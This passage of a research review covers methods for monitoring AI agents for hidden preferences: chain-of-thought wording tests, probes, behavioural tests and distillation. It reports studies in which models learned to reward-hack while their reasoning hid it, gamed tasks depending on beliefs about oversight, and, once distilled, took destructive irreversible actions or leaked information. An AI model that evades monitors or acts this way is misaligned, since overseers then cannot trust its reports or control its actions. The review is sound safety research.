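Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, while features typical of hacked solutions became 26% more frequent. If shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start (11 silent), there were 126 at the end (46 silent). In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.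 The penalized run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

A wording test could help most with silent shortcuts, but we can't tell from Google's figures whether the reasoning before a silent shortcut is worded differently from the reasoning before an honest solution. A company that trained its models to avoid the test's alarms would also risk removing the alarms faster than the behaviour.

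Another training method, the KL penalty, could weaken the wording test directly. It lowers a model's reward as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its token probabilities and the original model's grows. If the original model is also the monitor's reference model, the penalty reduces the evidence that the monitor adds up. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a KL penalty learned to hack while their reasoning described genuine attempts to solve the problem.

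Future models may also write down less of their reasoning, and a monitor that reads tokens can't compare choices that a model never writes down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of written steps.

### Decisions made before the reasoning

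A model may settle on an action before it writes out its reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues tested this in *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) with two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call a software tool. They trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict the decision from a model's activations at one position.

Just before the first word of reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.90 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) for both models on both benchmarks. The score dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the final one in more than 80% of cases, so the reasoning may have changed some decisions, but not most.

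A probe could do this without detecting a decision, for instance by detecting only that the prompt offers no suitable tool. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore added a steering vector derived from the activations before the reasoning. A vector from an unrelated task reversed no decisions, but at the strongest settings this one reversed between 11% and 79% of them, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering.

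The written reasoning often justified the reversal. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen normally replied that it couldn't play the song. With the steering vector, its reasoning covered the same facts but ended with a decision to call the tool, and it set the volume to 100.

*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports similar tests on five small models that had to choose between two answers. The table shows the range of probe scores and the models' average gain in accuracy from reasoning first, calculated from the paper's results.

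| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Probe score before reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is this behaviour socially acceptable? | −0.2 points | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | +1.2 points | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | +9.4 points | 0.81 to 0.96 |
| Does this conclusion follow logically? | +9.7 points | 0.69 to 0.88 |

The answer was easiest to predict where reasoning helped least. Steering along the probe's direction changed more than half of these models' answers but had little effect in a separate test on a reasoning model. When steering produced a wrong answer, the models sometimes invented facts to support it and sometimes stated correct facts that didn't support it.

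### Easy and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, as they reasoned through multiple-choice questions. At each stage of the reasoning, the researchers predicted the final answer in three ways: they applied a probe to the activations so far, forced the model to answer immediately with a prompt, and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

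On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe could predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, because the model goes on writing as if it were still deliberating. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the probe and the text reader improved at more similar rates. The table gives the average difference in how fast their accuracy rose. A value near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the activations did.

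| Model | Recall questions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The gap between the probe and the text reader nearly vanished on hard questions for DeepSeek-R1, but only halved for GPT-OSS. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the text reader could reply that the model had not yet indicated an answer, whereas the probe always had to choose one.

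Models backtracked or had sudden realisations almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted strongly, but results were inconsistent on whether the shift happened at the same point in the text. A word such as "wait", which is often a high-entropy forking token, may therefore help to identify responses with real uncertainty, but it does not reliably show when the model decided.

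### What a late position misses

A monitor that checks only open positions near the action can miss a decision made earlier in the text. Suppose the agent in the invented example first writes a sentence arguing for stopping or for going ahead, then names the action. The table shows an episode in which it argues for going ahead.

| Position | Reference model | Agent | Reference model's entropy | Average evidence |
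|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence argues for going ahead | 40% | 50% | 0.67 nats | 0.02 nats |
| "The risk is small, so the crew should proceed" | 98% | 98% | 0.10 nats | None |

By the time the agent names the action, the reference model would also choose it, because the preceding reasoning supports it. The preference has affected the outcome, but only the opening sentence of the reasoning contains evidence of that. The rest may include many places where several wordings would do, but monitoring those choices would reveal nothing about the decision unless the preference also happens to affect wording.

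Summing the log-likelihood ratio from the first token solves part of the problem, because the total includes evidence from anywhere in the text. A company could also use forced answers, a method from Boppana and colleagues. It would interrupt both models before any reasoning and at regular intervals afterward, ask for a decision, and compare the probabilities. A difference before the first word of reasoning would reveal an early leaning that a reader couldn't see. No known study has used forced answers this way to look for a preference.

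A monitor with access to a model's activations can follow a decision continuously. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues apply a probe at every token and call the resulting curve a probe trajectory. They describe each curve by features such as its trend, how much it fluctuates, and where it settles. In tests with four reasoning models and four datasets on safety and mathematics, the whole curve distinguished future behaviours better than a single probe reading did.

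The probe's scores also depended on how it combined activations across positions. Taking the strongest signal from any position gave scores of up to 0.95, while averaging over positions or using only the last token did little better than guessing. The useful signal was therefore probably confined to some positions and often absent from the last one.

If the trajectory is high from the start, a company would have reason to suspect that the later text may be performative. If it changes midway, the company would know where comparing the wording might be informative. But these probes predict what a model will do next, and a correct prediction doesn't show whether a hidden preference or an ordinary reading of the task led to it.

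### Traits in the records of agents

Agents leave a record of their actions as well as text, and a preference can pass to another model through a record that contains no harmful actions. Tang and Yen's student models learned from science solutions and showed some differences in tool choice. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) instead trained student models on an agent's plans.

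The teacher, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, first learned to delete files and accounts in 150 tasks where deletion was the right response. It then wrote 400 plans for 60 harmless tasks, such as recording test results. A filter discarded every plan that contained a word for deletion or named a destructive tool. Students trained on the remaining plans were then tested on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account that had unusual login activity.

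The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs. In a simulated environment that carried out the agents' actions, 33.9% of episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

Part of the difference comes from the format of the plans. Dang and colleagues trained a control teacher on the same tasks with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. Its students destroyed something first in 6.9% of the single-step trials. When agents could investigate before acting, the rate was 4.9% for these students and 24.9% for the deletion teacher's students, so a large effect specific to the trait remained.

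The number of alternatives on offer made a large difference to the single-step results. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Harmless alternatives offered | Original model destroys first | Student destroys first | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.2% | 82.7% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 40.6% | 68.2% | 3.1 |
| 5 | 9.2% | 49.9% | 10 |
| 10 | 1.4% | 37.1% | 42 |
| Full menu | 1.2% | 35.5% | 45 |

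The trait changed the odds of destruction most where the original model almost never destroyed anything. A monitor that checked only the positions where the reference model was undecided between destroying and sparing would therefore miss the most revealing ones. Selecting positions by token entropy, before grouping the options into destroying and sparing, might still catch them, since a model can be unsure which of ten harmless tools to use. But the percentages are averages over tasks, so the original model may have been undecided on a few of them.

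A simple classifier perfectly distinguished the teacher's filtered plans from the original model's, largely because the teacher wrote about 9 to 14 words per plan and the original model about 65. When the classifier had to distinguish the teacher's plans from those of the control teacher, which wrote in the same short form, it scored 0.85 to 0.88 using phrasing and 0.73 to 0.78 using the sequence of tools.

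These scores don't show that a monitor could recognise the trait. The classifier learned from plans labelled with the teacher that wrote them, and a monitor wouldn't have those labels. The deletion teacher also made milder choices in harmless tasks than the control teacher did, so an observer looking for signs of recklessness would have suspected the wrong agent. An AI auditor that had caught all five destructive test plans removed only one of 1,200 plans, and the trait still transferred.

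Dang and colleagues couldn't determine what carried the trait. The filter may have contributed, since it removed between 39% and 84% of the deletion teacher's plans but almost none of the controls' plans. The surviving plans covered a different mix of tasks, which an auditor who checks one plan at a time can't notice. But the trait also transferred between larger models, where the filter kept most of the data.

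*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained on synthetic records of agents with harmful intent. These models leaked information in 24.9% of later tests, and the rate was still 24.6% when every harmful action was removed from the records. Models trained on records written as harmless from the start leaked information in 15.5% of tests. The paper concludes that the intent is spread throughout the record, but the filtered records could also differ in structure from the harmless ones. The experiment measured what models learned and did not test whether an observer could have identified the harmful set.

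Distillation can change an agent's actions even when no special preference is involved. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a smaller programming agent trained on Claude's records, and finds that the entropy of the smaller agent's actions was 0.41 bits lower. A monitor that used an undistilled model as its reference could wrongly flag this difference as a sign of a preference.

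### Rare preferences and false alarms

Most agents a monitor checks may have no harmful preference. Suppose one agent in 1,000 does, and the monitor misses 5% of such agents and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag about 50 harmless agents for each harmful one, so about 2% of its alarms would be right. Its g-mean² would still be 0.90, which looks close to perfect.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but needs more text. In the table, the risk of a miss stays at 5%, and the choices are even with a tilt of 0.2, as in the earlier example.

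| Harmless agents wrongly flagged | Even choices needed per agent | False alarms per 1,000 agents | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,080 | 50 | 2% |
| 1% | 1,580 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 2,240 | 1 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 2,880 | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from 2% to 90% takes less than three times as much text. At the earlier rate of one useful choice per fifty tokens, that is about 144,000 tokens per agent, which a busy agent might write quickly. But this calculation assumes that false alarms happen only by chance. If a poorly matched reference model causes them, more text makes them more frequent.

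The example also treats the 1,000 agents as separate cases. If they are copies of one model with the same instructions, they share its trained preferences, so a company can pool their text and test it as one dataset.

### Comparison with simpler methods

| Method | Access needed | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | The written reasoning | Better than actions and outputs alone in almost all of OpenAI's settings | Misses what the model doesn't write |
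| Behavioural tests | The ability to give the agent chosen tasks | Large differences on ambiguous tasks in the study by Dang and colleagues | The tester must know what to test for |
| Internal probes | Activations and labelled examples | Tool decisions predicted before any reasoning | A prediction doesn't identify its cause |
| Comparing token probabilities | Logits from the agent and a matched reference model | No direct test | Any mismatch between the models can look like a preference |

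When the suspected behaviour is known, a behavioural test needs far less data than a test of wording. In the study by Dang and colleagues, the average student acted destructively in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model. At those rates, twelve randomly chosen tasks are enough to tell the two apart. Flagging an agent that acts destructively in two or more of them keeps the false positive and false negative rates each below 5%. Detecting the weakest student, which had a rate of 8.8%, would take about 90 tasks.

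Behavioural tests can also help explain why a model behaves as it does. In *why do models task game*, researchers changed what DeepSeek v4 Pro believed about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. Each belief affected whether the model gamed its task, which is evidence that the gaming was not just a crude habit. A difference in token probabilities does not provide this kind of explanation by itself. However, an agent may behave better than usual if it recognises a test, and a comparison of wording can avoid this problem by using records of the agent's ordinary work.

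The traces may be useful even if nobody can locate them. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes training a student on the outputs of a model with a hidden quirk, then asking the student about its behaviour. The students' answers described the quirk in detail, although the training data never explained it. Removing every example flagged as showing the quirk did not significantly change how often the answers described it. Training combines the evidence from many outputs, so this method doesn't require a list of open positions or a guess at which words the preference favours. It does require enough output to train a student, and for some quirks, these descriptions became more common and then rarer as training continued.
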